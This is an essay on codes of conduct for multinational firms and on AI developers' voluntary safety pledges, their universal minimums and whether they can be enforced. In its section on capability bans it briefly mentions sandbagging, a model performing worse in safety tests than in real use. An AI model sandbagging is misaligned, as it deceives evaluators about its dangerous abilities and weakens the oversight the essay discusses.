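# Universal minimum commitments for AI developers: their form and whether they can be enforced across countries

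## Codes of conduct for multinational firms and the pledges AI developers have made

A code of conduct is a published set of rules that a firm or group of firms says it will follow, beyond what the law already requires. Many multinational firms have signed such codes since the 1970s. Some codes contain a universal minimum, a small set of rules, such as bans on forced labour or bribery, that the firm is to follow in every country, whatever local law or custom allows. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, have made pledges in much the same form. Like the older multinationals, a developer may operate under many countries' laws, since it may train a model in one country and sell access to it in dozens of others. The worst harms people fear from these models, such as help in making a biological weapon, would also not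 stay within one country's borders.

### Why firms came to sign codes

A multinational firm has its headquarters in its home state and operates in other countries, called host states. A wage, a factory layout or a payment to an official that is illegal in one host state may be legal, or at least usual, in another, so a firm that obeys every local law can still treat its workers and neighbours very differently from place to place. The home state could impose one standard on the firm's whole business, but it seldom does, because legislatures mostly write laws for their own territory and courts usually read them that way. The United States made an exception in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, under which it can prosecute American companies for bribing foreign officials.

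Labour law also has a gap because it rests on the relation between an employer and an employee, as Murray points out in *Corporate Codes of Conduct and Labour Standards*. A multinational that buys from a contractor does not employ the contractor's workers, and the law that protects them probably does not extend to the contract between the two companies, even where its terms lead directly to the abuse. Firms can also move. Murray cites the toy maker Mattel, which shifted production from Hong Kong to Malaysia when Hong Kong's labour costs rose, and contracted 30% of production to India when Malaysia's rose. Host governments that fear such departures have a reason to keep their rules light, and some have set up export zones where they waive workers' rights.

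In the 1960s and 1970s, many developing countries turned against multinationals. In *International Codes of Conduct for Multinational Corporations*, Evan (1998) blames plainly illegal and unethical acts by the companies, which violated the sovereignty of host governments and the human rights of their citizens. Murray identifies the defining incident as the scandal over ITT, an American conglomerate that had tried to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. Some governments acted alone. Murray cites Kathryn Sikkink's count of 22 developing countries that passed laws to control multinationals between 1967 and 1980.

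The United Nations tried to write a single code for all multinational firms. In 1974 it called for a New International Economic Order, and a Group of Eminent Persons convened by its Economic and Social Council recommended international action on multinationals, including the coordination of national labour laws. Governments then negotiated a draft code until 1992, when they gave up. Many developing countries had wanted binding duties for firms. The industrial countries would accept only recommendations, and they wanted the code to cover the conduct of host governments too, such as what a government owes a foreign owner when it nationalises a plant. By the end of the 1980s, many developing countries were also competing for the investment they had earlier hoped to restrain. In 2003 a UN body of experts approved draft norms on the human rights duties of companies, but a year later the Commission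 on Human Rights declared that the draft had no legal standing.

Frederick, in *The moral authority of transnational corporate codes* (1991), found four competing grounds for the guidelines that governments had by then adopted: national sovereignty, social equity, market integrity, and human rights. Sovereignty and human rights conflict over a universal minimum. A host government that asserts its sovereignty expects foreign firms to follow local law, but a minimum based on human rights may require a firm to refuse something local law permits or even orders. Frederick gave human rights priority. Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee, among others, have looked for a minimum that does not depend on ranking such principles. They proposed hypernorms, which are norms so basic that people can judge local norms by them.

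Business mostly preferred to write its own rules. An American business group that reviewed the existing guidelines in 1975 concluded that a general code across industries would not work and that individual companies should set their own standards. Murray, writing in the late 1990s, thought this preference was as strong as ever. She argues that a firm generally agrees to limit its own power when it calculates that doing so is to its advantage. Interest in codes faded in the 1980s, when governments in rich and poor countries were deregulating and firms felt less pressure to account for their conduct. It revived with the consumer and shareholder campaigns of the 1990s. Murray suspects that companies also wanted to head off labour rules in the World Trade Organization, which unions and some governments were pressing for, and could cite their codes as an argument against such rules.

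### Who writes a code

The simplest case is a company's own code. In 1991 the clothing company Levi Strauss published terms that its contractors abroad had to meet, on matters such as child labour and working hours. A company can make its code specific because it knows the business, but it also interprets the code and can change it at will. Many early company codes were not specific. A 1985 review by John Kline, which Murray summarises, found that most dealt with conduct inside the company and were poorly suited to the variety of international business, while those that addressed outsiders had little operational detail or credibility.

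When competitors adopt an industry code together, each worries less about losing business to less scrupulous rivals than it would if it acted alone. The makers of infant formula drew up a code through their trade council in 1975, but it did not settle the controversy over how they sold their products in poor countries. The World Health Organization and UNICEF followed with a code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes in 1981, and in 1984 Nestlé reached an agreement with campaign groups on how it would carry out that code.

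Governments have also written codes for firms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises in 1976 as part of a declaration on investment. The guidelines are joint recommendations from governments to companies, and the governments expect companies to comply even without signing them. The International Labour Organization, in which unions and employers are represented alongside governments, adopted a declaration on multinationals in 1977.

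Two later texts came from the United Nations. The UN Global Compact, which Secretary-General Kofi Annan launched in 2000, is a list of short principles (now ten) on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins through a letter from its chief executive and then reports on its progress every year. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, have no members. Under them, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and both have a part in providing remedies to victims. Companies have this responsibility wherever they operate, whether or not the local government meets its own duty. Of all these texts, the Guiding Principles come nearest to a general statement of a universal minimum, though they created no new legal obligations.

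Some influential codes were not written by firms or governments. Leon Sullivan, an American clergyman, wrote the 1977 principles for US companies in South Africa, and the MacBride Principles of 1984 served a similar purpose for US firms in Northern Ireland.

### What "voluntary" and "enforceable" mean

A commitment is a statement by which a named firm binds itself to do or not do something, and it is voluntary if the firm had no legal duty to make it. A voluntary commitment made in public may still have legal effects, although people often use "voluntary" as if it meant "without consequences". A loan agreement, for example, is voluntary on both sides, but a court will still make the borrower repay.

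A commitment is enforceable if someone can detect a breach, someone is entitled to complain about it, someone decides whether it occurred, and a breach has consequences. If any of these is missing, the commitment depends at that step on the firm's goodwill or on luck.

Breaches are hard to detect when they take place inside the firm. An inspector can count a factory's fire exits, but an outsider who wants to know how well an AI developer guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) has to rely largely on what the developer discloses. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) met this difficulty in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored companies on their 2023 pledges. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish evidence of what they did. A company could therefore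 keep the other seven and still look, from outside, the same as one that had done nothing.

The right to complain matters because the people who notice a breach are often not the people the firm made its promise to. The OECD Guidelines extend this right unusually widely. Each government that adheres to them must run an office called a National Contact Point, and since 2000 a union, campaign group or local community has been able to bring it a case about a company's conduct. Many company codes don't name anyone outside the firm who may complain.

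Someone also has to decide whether a company has kept its commitments. Murray calls the company code an essentially self-policing instrument, and a firm that judges its own case has obvious reasons to find in its own favour. A National Contact Point, which is at least separate from the company, offers mediation. If that fails, it publishes a statement, and some contact points use the statement to say whether the company observed the Guidelines.

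However, it cannot fine anyone, and penalties are the weakest part of most codes. The Global Compact removes companies that stop reporting, so companies are usually penalized for failing to report and much less often for bad conduct. Pressure may come from elsewhere, including shareholders. In May 1997 campaigners asked Shell's shareholders to subject the company's environmental and human rights practices in Nigeria to an external audit. The motion failed, but 11% of the shareholders voted against the board, and *The Times* called the result a huge blow to the company. How easily a firm can ignore such pressure depends on its owners and customers, whom a code does not control.

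A statute does not supply all four parts by itself. Murray notes that people who work at home or in the informal economy are often invisible to national labour law, which therefore fails them at detection, just as a company code might. Still, she did not think codes could replace law. Even an ideal code covers only the employees of one company, or at best those of its suppliers as well, and she wanted an enforceable minimum of labour standards for all workers.

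### The pledges of AI developers

Governments seeking promises from AI developers had some of the same reasons for choosing voluntary ones. Wang and colleagues observe that companies can try out different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and can follow one approach across countries with different legal and political systems. They also note that a company may stay out, sign and ignore the recommendations, carry out only part of them, or act in ways that nobody can verify, and that the public may meanwhile believe the company has changed its conduct.

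In October 2023 the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed an international code for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, named after the group's Hiroshima summit that year. The code has eleven points. Developers are to identify and reduce risks before and after release, using outside testers as well as their own. They are also to watch for misuse, publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and adopt and disclose policies for managing risk. The other points cover the security of model weights, watermarks or other marks of origin on AI-generated content, safety research, work on problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. Many of the points are qualified by phrases such as "where appropriate", and the G7 governments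 asked for all of them only in proportion to the risk.

One passage of the G7's Hiroshima code is closer to a prohibition, saying that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, do particular harm to individuals or communities, facilitate terrorism or criminal misuse, or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. These grounds are so broad that two honest developers could disagree about whether a given model falls under them. The G7 also asked companies to act in line with the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines, so these older codes for multinationals are already part of what governments expect of AI developers. The Hiroshima code is weak on enforcement. Since 2025 developers have been able to report on their own practice through the OECD, which makes breaches somewhat easier to detect, but no one is responsible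 for ruling on complaints.

Seven other pledges can be compared with it. The comparison counts a practice as forbidden outright only if the firm may not weigh it against profit, custom or local law. The number of firms involved is not always clear. Sixteen had agreed to the Seoul text when the British and South Korean governments announced it, according to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). For the Paris statement, Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) names ten companies and cites the Canadian prime minister's office. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also gives ten, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven participants. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement of the Dumfries House Principles, *Ditchley launches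 the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names six companies among the participants and no signatories. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III diez* (2026) includes a passage on absolute limits, taken from *The Guardian*.

| Pledge | Who wrote it | How many firms | What it forbids outright | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
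| White House commitments, 2023 | The White House and the firms | 16: seven in July 2023, eight that September, Apple in July 2024 | Nothing | Nobody; Wang and colleagues found no monitoring mechanism | No penalty |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | The G7 governments | Addressed to all developers of advanced AI | AI that undermines democratic values, facilitates terrorism or crime, or poses substantial risks ("should not") | The firms, which can report through the OECD | No penalty |
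| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The British and South Korean governments and the firms | 16 at the announcement | Developing or deploying a model if the firm cannot keep its risks below the thresholds it has set | The firms, which publish safety frameworks | No penalty stated |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China | 17 at first | Nothing | The firms | No penalty stated |
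| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Independent experts, for the European Commission | About 26 at first | Going ahead with a model whose systemic risks are not acceptable (safety chapter) | The Commission's AI Office | Nothing under the code itself; fines are possible under the EU's AI Act |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The White House and the firms | 6 | No ban reported | An external auditor and a committee of the firm's board | No legal penalty |
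| Paris statement, November 2026 | Governments and firms, at France's initiative | 10 | No ban reported | Independent evaluators; no single body named | No sanctions in the French communiqué, according to Libnanews |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Industry participants, in talks that the Ditchley Foundation facilitated | No list of signatories | Nothing yet: absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems await international agreement, Infobae reports | Nobody named | A call for accountability, without a procedure |

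## A moral minimum that rests on no single doctrine

Frederick ranked human rights above the other grounds for a code, but a firm's employees, customers and host governments will not all accept that ranking. A pluralist code does not need a ranking, because people with different moral doctrines can each accept the code for their own reasons. The argument for such a code rests on four claims: firms that operate in many countries face lasting moral disagreement; different doctrines nevertheless condemn some of the same practices; people who condemn a practice can agree to forbid it without agreeing on why it is wrong; and what they agree on is specific enough to guide a manager's conduct. The last two claims are in tension, because the more exactly a drafter defines a forbidden practice, the more the reasons for forbidding it matter.

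### Why the disagreement lasts

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that free people who reason carefully and in good faith will still arrive at different religious and philosophical doctrines. They differ because the evidence on hard questions is mixed, people give the same considerations different weight, moral concepts are vague at the edges, and people's life experiences affect their judgment. On this account, disagreement doesn't mean that one side is foolish or dishonest, and more discussion probably won't end it. Rawls was writing about the citizens of a single democracy, but a multinational firm deals with a wider range of people, many of whom have never lived under the same institutions.

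Some differences between countries look moral but come from differences in income. In *The Ethics of International Business* (1989), Donaldson suggested that when a host country has a lower standard because it is poorer, managers should ask whether people in the firm's home country would accept the practice if they were equally poor. A country short of food may tolerate more pollution from a fertiliser plant than a rich one would, and the rich country might once have made the same choice. Other differences, such as a custom of hiring employees' relatives, have little to do with income. Donaldson would let a firm follow such a custom only if it could not do business there otherwise and the custom did not clearly violate a basic international right.

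People who disagree about many moral questions may still agree that some practices are wrong, and finding out requires comparing what their doctrines condemn. Lasting disagreement therefore does not establish the sceptic's conclusion that no practice is wrong everywhere and that a firm should simply obey local law. Obeying local law is not neutral. A firm that complied with a law requiring segregation at work, for example, would be siding with the government against some of its own employees.

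### What different doctrines condemn

By the end of the 1980s, four quite different bodies had written international codes for multinationals, at least in draft: the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business; the OECD; the International Labour Organization; and the UN Commission on Transnational Corporations, where developing countries had considerable influence. The codes emphasise different aspects of business behaviour but agree substantially on many of the moral duties of multinational firms. This is some evidence of overlap, particularly since business had an interest in leaving duties out. It is weaker evidence than four independent codes would be, because many of the same governments took part in more than one of the negotiations. Agreement on many duties was also not enough for governments to adopt the UN draft.

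In *The moral authority of transnational corporate codes*, Frederick looked for the moral basis of this agreement. He thought human rights should take priority both for deontological reasons, meaning duties that hold whatever the consequences, and because of values that people have learned through experience. He saw in the guidelines the beginnings of a corporate ethic that crosses cultures, though he acknowledged many obstacles to getting firms to act on them. His argument is partly pluralist, since it supports the same conclusion in two ways. But it still asks everyone to accept human rights as the foundation, and someone who thinks first of duties to God or family might reject that and yet agree with most of the guidelines.

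Donaldson and Dunfee, two American business ethicists, left more room for such a person. They set out their integrative social contracts theory in a 1994 article and a book, *Ties That Bind* (1999). The theory begins with an imagined agreement among everyone who takes part in economic life, made before they know their own economic position. Because these people realise that general moral theory can't settle every detail of business in advance, they would let communities, such as a firm, an industry or a nation, make many of their own rules. Donaldson and Dunfee called this room for local choice "moral free space".

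A community's rule binds its members only if they have consented to it, which requires that they be free to object and to leave. The rule must also be compatible with hypernorms, which override local norms. Donaldson and Dunfee offer rules of priority for cases where two communities' rules pass these tests but conflict. For instance, a transaction that affects only one community normally follows that community's rule, and a well-defined rule normally takes priority over a vague one. Donaldson used gift-giving in Japan as an example of moral free space. An American firm might forbid its buyers at home from accepting gifts but let its office in Japan exchange them, since they are an ordinary courtesy there. Bribing a building inspector to ignore a cracked wall would still be wrong in both countries.

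To apply the theory, people must be able to recognise a hypernorm, and critics have objected that the theory lacks a clear test for one. In 1994 Donaldson and Dunfee left open whether hypernorms rest on reason alone or partly on history. In the book they listed eleven kinds of evidence for a hypernorm, including support from major religions and philosophies, the laws of many countries, global business organisations and international professional bodies. They proposed that if two or more kinds support a principle, a manager should presume it is a hypernorm unless someone shows otherwise.

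Requiring only two kinds of evidence is a low bar, and the kinds are not independent. The same executives may write an industry standard and sit on the committee of the business organisation that endorses it. The evidence also depends on when it is gathered. In 1750 a researcher with this list would have found slavery lawful in many countries and defended by religious and philosophical authorities, and would not have found a ban on it. Donaldson and Dunfee can reply that the presumption is rebuttable, but rebutting it in 1750 would have required a moral argument, and doctrines differ on which moral arguments are good. The list is therefore better for identifying norms that few people now dispute, which is mainly what a pluralist code needs, than for proving norms that many dispute.

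Another objection is that drafters pass off their own culture as universal. In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association warned that it might express only the values of Western Europe and America. In 1993, Asian governments meeting in Bangkok accepted that human rights are universal but wanted others to bear in mind each region's history, culture and religion. Corporate codes are more open to this objection than the Declaration is, because firms and campaigners from rich countries write most of them.

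The origin of a norm does not determine who accepts it, though. Around the time of the Bangkok meeting, Asian campaign groups issued their own declaration, which defended universal rights as rooted in many cultures. These groups had an interest in norms that some of their governments found inconvenient. Similarly, a worker whose employer has confiscated her passport has an interest in the rule against it, and is unlikely to object that the rule came from Geneva. Chinese and Western texts on AI also cover several of the same dangers.

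The objection is stronger against what drafters leave out. A code could contain only norms that everyone accepts and still be one-sided if, for example, it protected a firm's property but did not address whether the firm's workers could afford to eat. A better test of universality is to ask people in host states what they would add.

### Agreeing on the practice and not on the reason

In 1947 UNESCO asked philosophers and public figures in many countries for their views on human rights. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who took part, later said that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, so long as nobody asked them why. Rawls and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein each developed a theory of how such an agreement can work.

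Rawls called his version an overlapping consensus, in which people with different doctrines endorse the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons found in their own doctrine. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because faith has to be free, and a follower of Kant because people should govern themselves. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, or *modus vivendi*, which each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. An overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power because people support it on moral grounds rather than as a bargain.

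This distinction is a problem for codes of conduct. If firms generally sign out of self-interest, as Murray thought, then a code is a truce in Rawls's terms. A firm also doesn't hold a moral doctrine the way a person does. It makes more sense to look for the consensus among the people who can put pressure on the firm, such as its engineers, investors, customers and regulators. If they condemn the same practice for their own moral reasons, the firm has a lasting reason to avoid it, even if its directors only care about the share price.

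Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges on the same court often agree on who should win a case, and on a narrow reason for it, while disagreeing about the general theory of law or morality behind it. Sunstein usually looked for agreement on particular results like these, whereas Rawls looked for it on principles for a whole society. He noted that people can also agree on an abstract principle and disagree about cases, as when citizens accept a constitutional guarantee of equality but argue about what it requires. Sunstein thought that leaving deep reasons unstated lets people reach a decision without first settling philosophy, avoids telling those who lose that their most basic beliefs are false, and allows the law to change as opinion does. He did not think such agreements were always good, since people may agree on something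 unjust.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They were concerned about a division between researchers working on harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and those working on the dangers of much more capable systems. They proposed that the two groups cooperate on policy projects both had reason to want, while keeping their different views about which problems mattered most. Because these researchers share a field and a broad aim, the proposal gives less support to the idea that rival firms or governments could do the same.

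When a new case shows that two judges had different reasons for an earlier decision, the court hears argument and decides again. Most codes have nobody to do this, so each firm will extend the rule to new cases according to its own reasons. Agreement on a practice is therefore enough only for cases in which all the firms' reasons lead to the same result.

### Three norms, stated generally and then precisely

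Almost every doctrine in use today supports a ban on slavery. Followers of Kant object that slavery treats a person as a mere instrument, utilitarians object to the suffering, libertarians hold that people own themselves, and Christians and Muslims can point to the equal standing of human beings before God. In the Slavery Convention of 1926, governments agreed to define slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any of the powers of ownership.

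Few firms today claim to own people, so a useful code must also cover forced labour. The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines this as work that a person is made to do under threat of a penalty and has not volunteered for. Its exceptions include military service and some prison labour, but a public authority must supervise the prisoners and may not hire them out to private companies. The United States has not ratified the convention, and its constitution permits involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime. A ban on all prison-made goods would therefore go beyond what some governments accept.

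Debt is an even harder case. Suppose a migrant pays a recruiter a year's wages for a factory job and can't afford to leave until she has earned the money back. A libertarian who condemns slavery because the slave never consented may accept this contract if the migrant signed it freely, but someone who condemns it because it puts one person in another's power probably won't.

Nearly every country has joined the United Nations Convention against Corruption of 2003, so "no bribery" also looks universal. But the laws differ in detail, even between countries with similar traditions. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has an exception for small payments that speed up routine official acts, such as issuing a permit. The British Bribery Act of 2010 has no such exception, and it also covers bribes between private companies. Different reasons for condemning bribery help to explain the difference.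 A small fee that every applicant pays does little harm if bribery is wrong because it wins contracts for the worse bidder, but the fee is still wrong if the reason is that officials owe the public their services without extra payment.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states may not make biological weapons or help anyone else to do so. Almost every state has joined, and no major moral doctrine defends such weapons. The ban covers agents whose type and quantity have no peaceful justification, rather than a fixed list of germs, because laboratories need many of the same germs for vaccines. The convention has no inspectors, so its parties have never had to agree, case by case, on which agents and quantities are justified.

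For an AI developer, the general rule would be to give no help in making biological weapons. Everyone agrees on the aim, but it is unclear what counts as help. An explanation of how a virus enters a cell is useful to a student and might be slightly useful to an attacker. People may disagree about whether the developer is responsible only if it knew what the user intended, or whether a foreseeable risk is enough. A utilitarian would accept a small added risk in return for a large gain in medicine, whereas someone who thinks one must never assist mass killing might accept none. These disagreements are about risk and responsibility, so agreeing that the weapons are evil does not resolve them.

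In all three examples, people disagree about how to define the whole practice but agree more readily on rules against particular acts. "No supervisor may keep a worker's passport" is precise, and people can support it whatever they think of prison labour or debt. "No payment to an official beyond the published fee" is just as clear, but the American exception shows that it goes beyond the consensus. A firm can still adopt that rule if it presents it as its own choice and not as something all moral traditions require. For biological weapons, a code might forbid step-by-step instructions for making a known pathogen spread more easily. The firm would then need another way to handle the many borderline requests that this rule would leave undecided.

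### The minimum as a ceiling

Even a well-drafted minimum covers little of what a firm does, and critics worry that firms will treat it as all that morality requires. Donaldson's earlier book explained the distinction behind this worry by drawing on the philosopher Henry Shue, who held that every basic right creates three duties: to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from others who would, and to aid those already deprived. Donaldson thought firms always have a duty to avoid depriving people, sometimes have a duty to protect them, and generally have no duty to aid them. On this view, a chemical company must not poison a village's water but need not build the village a clinic.

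A minimum might keep standards of conduct low in two practical ways. If every firm in an industry passes the same test, customers cannot easily see which firms do more, so those firms get no reward for the extra cost. Firms can also cite a code as a reason not to legislate, as Murray suspected they did over labour rules in world trade.

Defenders can reply that the minimum was meant to work alongside other rules. In Donaldson and Dunfee's theory, firms are still bound by stricter local law and, in moral free space, by the legitimate rules of local communities. A code can include this principle and set a date for raising its standards. The reply is sound as moral theory, but it may not change what firms do. The code's value depends largely on how firms would have behaved without it, since a minimum helps where it replaces no existing rule but does harm if it displaces a stricter law.

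### A code made of questions

Some writers have given managers questions and left the answers to them. In 1932 Herbert Taylor, a Chicago businessman, wrote four for the employees of a struggling cookware company. Employees were to ask whether what they thought, said or did was true, was fair to all concerned, would build goodwill and better friendships, and would benefit all concerned. Rotary International, the association of business clubs, later adopted the questions. Laura Nash, an American business ethicist, proposed a list of twelve in *Ethics Without the Sermon* (1981). A manager using her list asks, among other things, how the problem would look from the other side, whom the decision could injure, whether the people affected can discuss it beforehand, and whether the manager could disclose it without qualms to the board, family and society as a whole.

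A code made up of questions avoids much of the difficulty over definitions, because people need only agree that a question is worth asking. The same question can also be asked about cases the drafters didn't foresee, which is valuable in a field that changes as quickly as AI. Questions also apply above the minimum, where a list of prohibitions gives no guidance.

But people who agree on the questions can still disagree on the answers. Two managers can both ask whether a payment is fair to all concerned, decide differently, and each have followed the code. The person answering is often the one who wants to go ahead. And since no answer breaches the code, an outsider can't point to a violation. A firm could improve on this by requiring someone other than the project's sponsor to write the answers before a decision, and by publishing them. Others could then detect a missing answer, which would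 be a breach, but a bad answer still wouldn't be one. Questions are therefore a poor substitute for the few prohibitions people already agree on. They suit the larger area where people disagree, so a code could use both.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation published on 4 December 2026, are a recent attempt at common ground among AI developers. King Charles III had brought people from the industry together in Scotland that September. The foundation says the principles aim to set out human values and limits by which to judge choices, and to help people "ask the right questions" about new dilemmas. It adds that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system and cannot resolve every philosophical question, such as what form AI will ultimately take, or what it would mean for people's sense of self if humans were no longer the only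 source of advanced intelligence. The result resembles one of Sunstein's agreements, which leave out deep theory, and is also partly a question code.

However, the principles include some contested doctrine. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, and the first is that AI is an essential engine of human progress. A person who thinks AI should never help to make weapons may well doubt that, but to endorse the principles they would have to accept this favourable view of the technology along with the limits on it. A universal minimum does not need this heading. Other headings, such as fair sharing of benefits and burdens, will attract almost anyone because they leave open what is fair.

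The text is more specific beneath its headings. Thesis9, relaying Politico, reports that it calls for a route of appeal to a person whenever AI contributes to the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty must remain human decisions, and the human's part must be real and not ceremonial. This requirement comes closest to a rule that different doctrines could support. A believer in human dignity may think that only a person should judge a person, and a utilitarian may expect fewer disasters. The rule's precise meaning is less certain. If a doctor approves hundreds of an AI system's refusals of treatment in a morning, she has formally made each decision, but the two supporters might disagree about whether her approval counts as a real human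 decision.

The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes another sentence, which gives developers and deployers (those who put a model to use) "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". This makes them answerable for harms they could have foreseen, which a general ban on helping attackers would not do, but "proportionate" leaves open how to divide the blame. The drafters wrote no rule of their own on biological weapons and instead called for international agreement on absolute limits. States agreed long ago not to make such weapons or help others make them, so they presumably still have to agree on what that commitment requires of companies.

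It is also unclear whose consensus this is. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, writes on behalf of the King's Foundation that the principles recognise the knowledge in different communities and cultures. Yet every company that Ditchley names as a participant is American or has an American owner. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* (2026) reports that the Vatican's ambassador to Britain attended the launch, but this does not show that the Vatican helped draft the principles. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) mentions representatives of government and academia in the confidential drafting talks. The King had heard of "robust debate" and some disagreement. Without a record of who objected to what, outsiders can't tell whether the participants found an overlap between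 doctrines or only agreed on wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

Reports differ on whether the firms signed. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* (2026) says they agreed to the principles, and Thesis9 refers to "signatories". But Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, describes a five-page document with no list of signatories, and Freedom Bunker reports that no company formally signed. It adds that royal sources told the PA news agency the companies showed voluntary support by helping with the draft and attending the reception. Ditchley's own statement is the best evidence, and it fits Freedom Bunker's account. The statement refers to "participants from" the companies who contributed and mentions no signature. It also quotes George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, as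 saying "we welcome" the principles.

The firms therefore took part and expressed support, but they did not sign. On this evidence, no named firm has promised to follow any of the ten principles, so they are not yet a commitment in the sense used here. Journalists and campaigners can still quote the principles back at the companies that helped write them, as Thesis9 points out, though a company could answer that it had only joined a discussion. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a separate global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

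## Practices a code forbids outright

A code forbids an intolerable practice outright. A manager has to decide whether a proposed act falls under the ban, but must not consider whether profit, custom or local law justifies an exception. Firms also include other kinds of statement in the same documents, which readers can easily mistake for bans. For example, an AI developer might publish a ban on ever selling its users' medical conversations alongside statements that it values openness, will reduce the chance of its models helping criminals, and will add safeguards once a model can help a novice make a known pathogen.

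Only the promise about medical conversations is a ban. Openness is a value, and the firm may give up some of it for something else, such as security. Helping criminals is a risk, and a firm that has reduced it as far as it reasonably can has kept its word, even if some risk remains. The sentence about pathogens states a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the firm says it will act. The firm is at fault only if its model reaches that threshold and it then fails to act as promised.

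An outright ban is what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It forbids violating a right once even to prevent five violations elsewhere, which a person who treated respect for the right as a goal would do. Under such a ban, a firm may not pay one bribe to keep a factory open, even if the rival who would take over the factory would pay ten. That can look irrational, and Nozick left open whether such constraints hold when the alternative is a catastrophe. The practical argument for them is that managers under pressure judge exceptions badly, and each exception makes the next one easier to ask for. Since a ban will sometimes give the wrong answer, drafters should probably use few bans, and use them where good exceptions are rare.

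### Acts, outcomes and capabilities

A ban on an act, such as paying a bribe, is the easiest kind of rule to obey, because a firm can always refrain. Anyone checking for bribes has to find a payment, learn who received it and work out what the firm wanted in return. Firms hide bribes, but the payments usually leave traces, such as a consultant's fee far larger than the work justifies.

A code could instead forbid an outcome, such as mass casualties. Thousands of deaths would be obvious, but it may take years to establish whether a particular company's product contributed, and by then the ban would have failed to prevent them. Compliance would also depend partly on luck, since a firm that took a reckless risk ten times without an accident would not have breached the code. Outcomes are more useful for deciding which acts and capabilities to worry about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025),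 the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

A ban on a capability would forbid a developer from having, for instance, a model that can help a novice make a pathogen. Testing can reveal a breach before anyone is hurt, but a tester who fails to elicit the ability may not have tried the right method. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and tests versions that rarely refuse. It also worries about sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than in real use. An outsider who can only use the public product, with its refusals and filters, can't do this kind of checking.

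Even a good test may not give a clear answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the safety testing of one of its models, includes 60 questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI set its warning level at 80%, the experts' consensus score. The model scored 63% without adjustment and 90% if every refusal counted as a correct answer, so whether it reached the warning level depended on how OpenAI treated refusals.

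A firm could also break a ban on a capability, unlike a ban on an act, without having decided to. It trains a model to be good at biology or programming in general and finds out afterwards what dangerous things the model can do. The drafter therefore has to say whether the firm must delete the model, lock it away or only keep it from the public.

### Hard cases

Even a ban on child labour can leave some children worse off. In the early 1990s, a bill in the US Congress threatened to shut out imports made by children, and garment factories in Bangladesh dismissed tens of thousands of child workers. UNICEF later reported that some had moved to more dangerous work, including stone-crushing and prostitution. Levi Strauss took a different course when it found under-age workers at two contractors in Bangladesh. The contractors kept paying the children while they went to school, Levi Strauss paid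 for their books and uniforms, and the children could return to their jobs at 14.

The case shows that "employ no children" is an incomplete rule, not that a firm should tolerate child labour. The rule omits what a firm owes a child it already employs, and the cheapest way to comply is to dismiss the child without further help. International law also distinguishes the worst forms of child labour from work below a general minimum age. Every member state of the International Labour Organization has ratified its 1999 convention against the worst forms, such as slavery, prostitution and hazardous work. The organization's 1973 convention on minimum age lets poorer countries set a lower age and allows light work at younger ages still. A code could forbid the worst forms outright and pair the general age limit with a stated procedure for children found at work.

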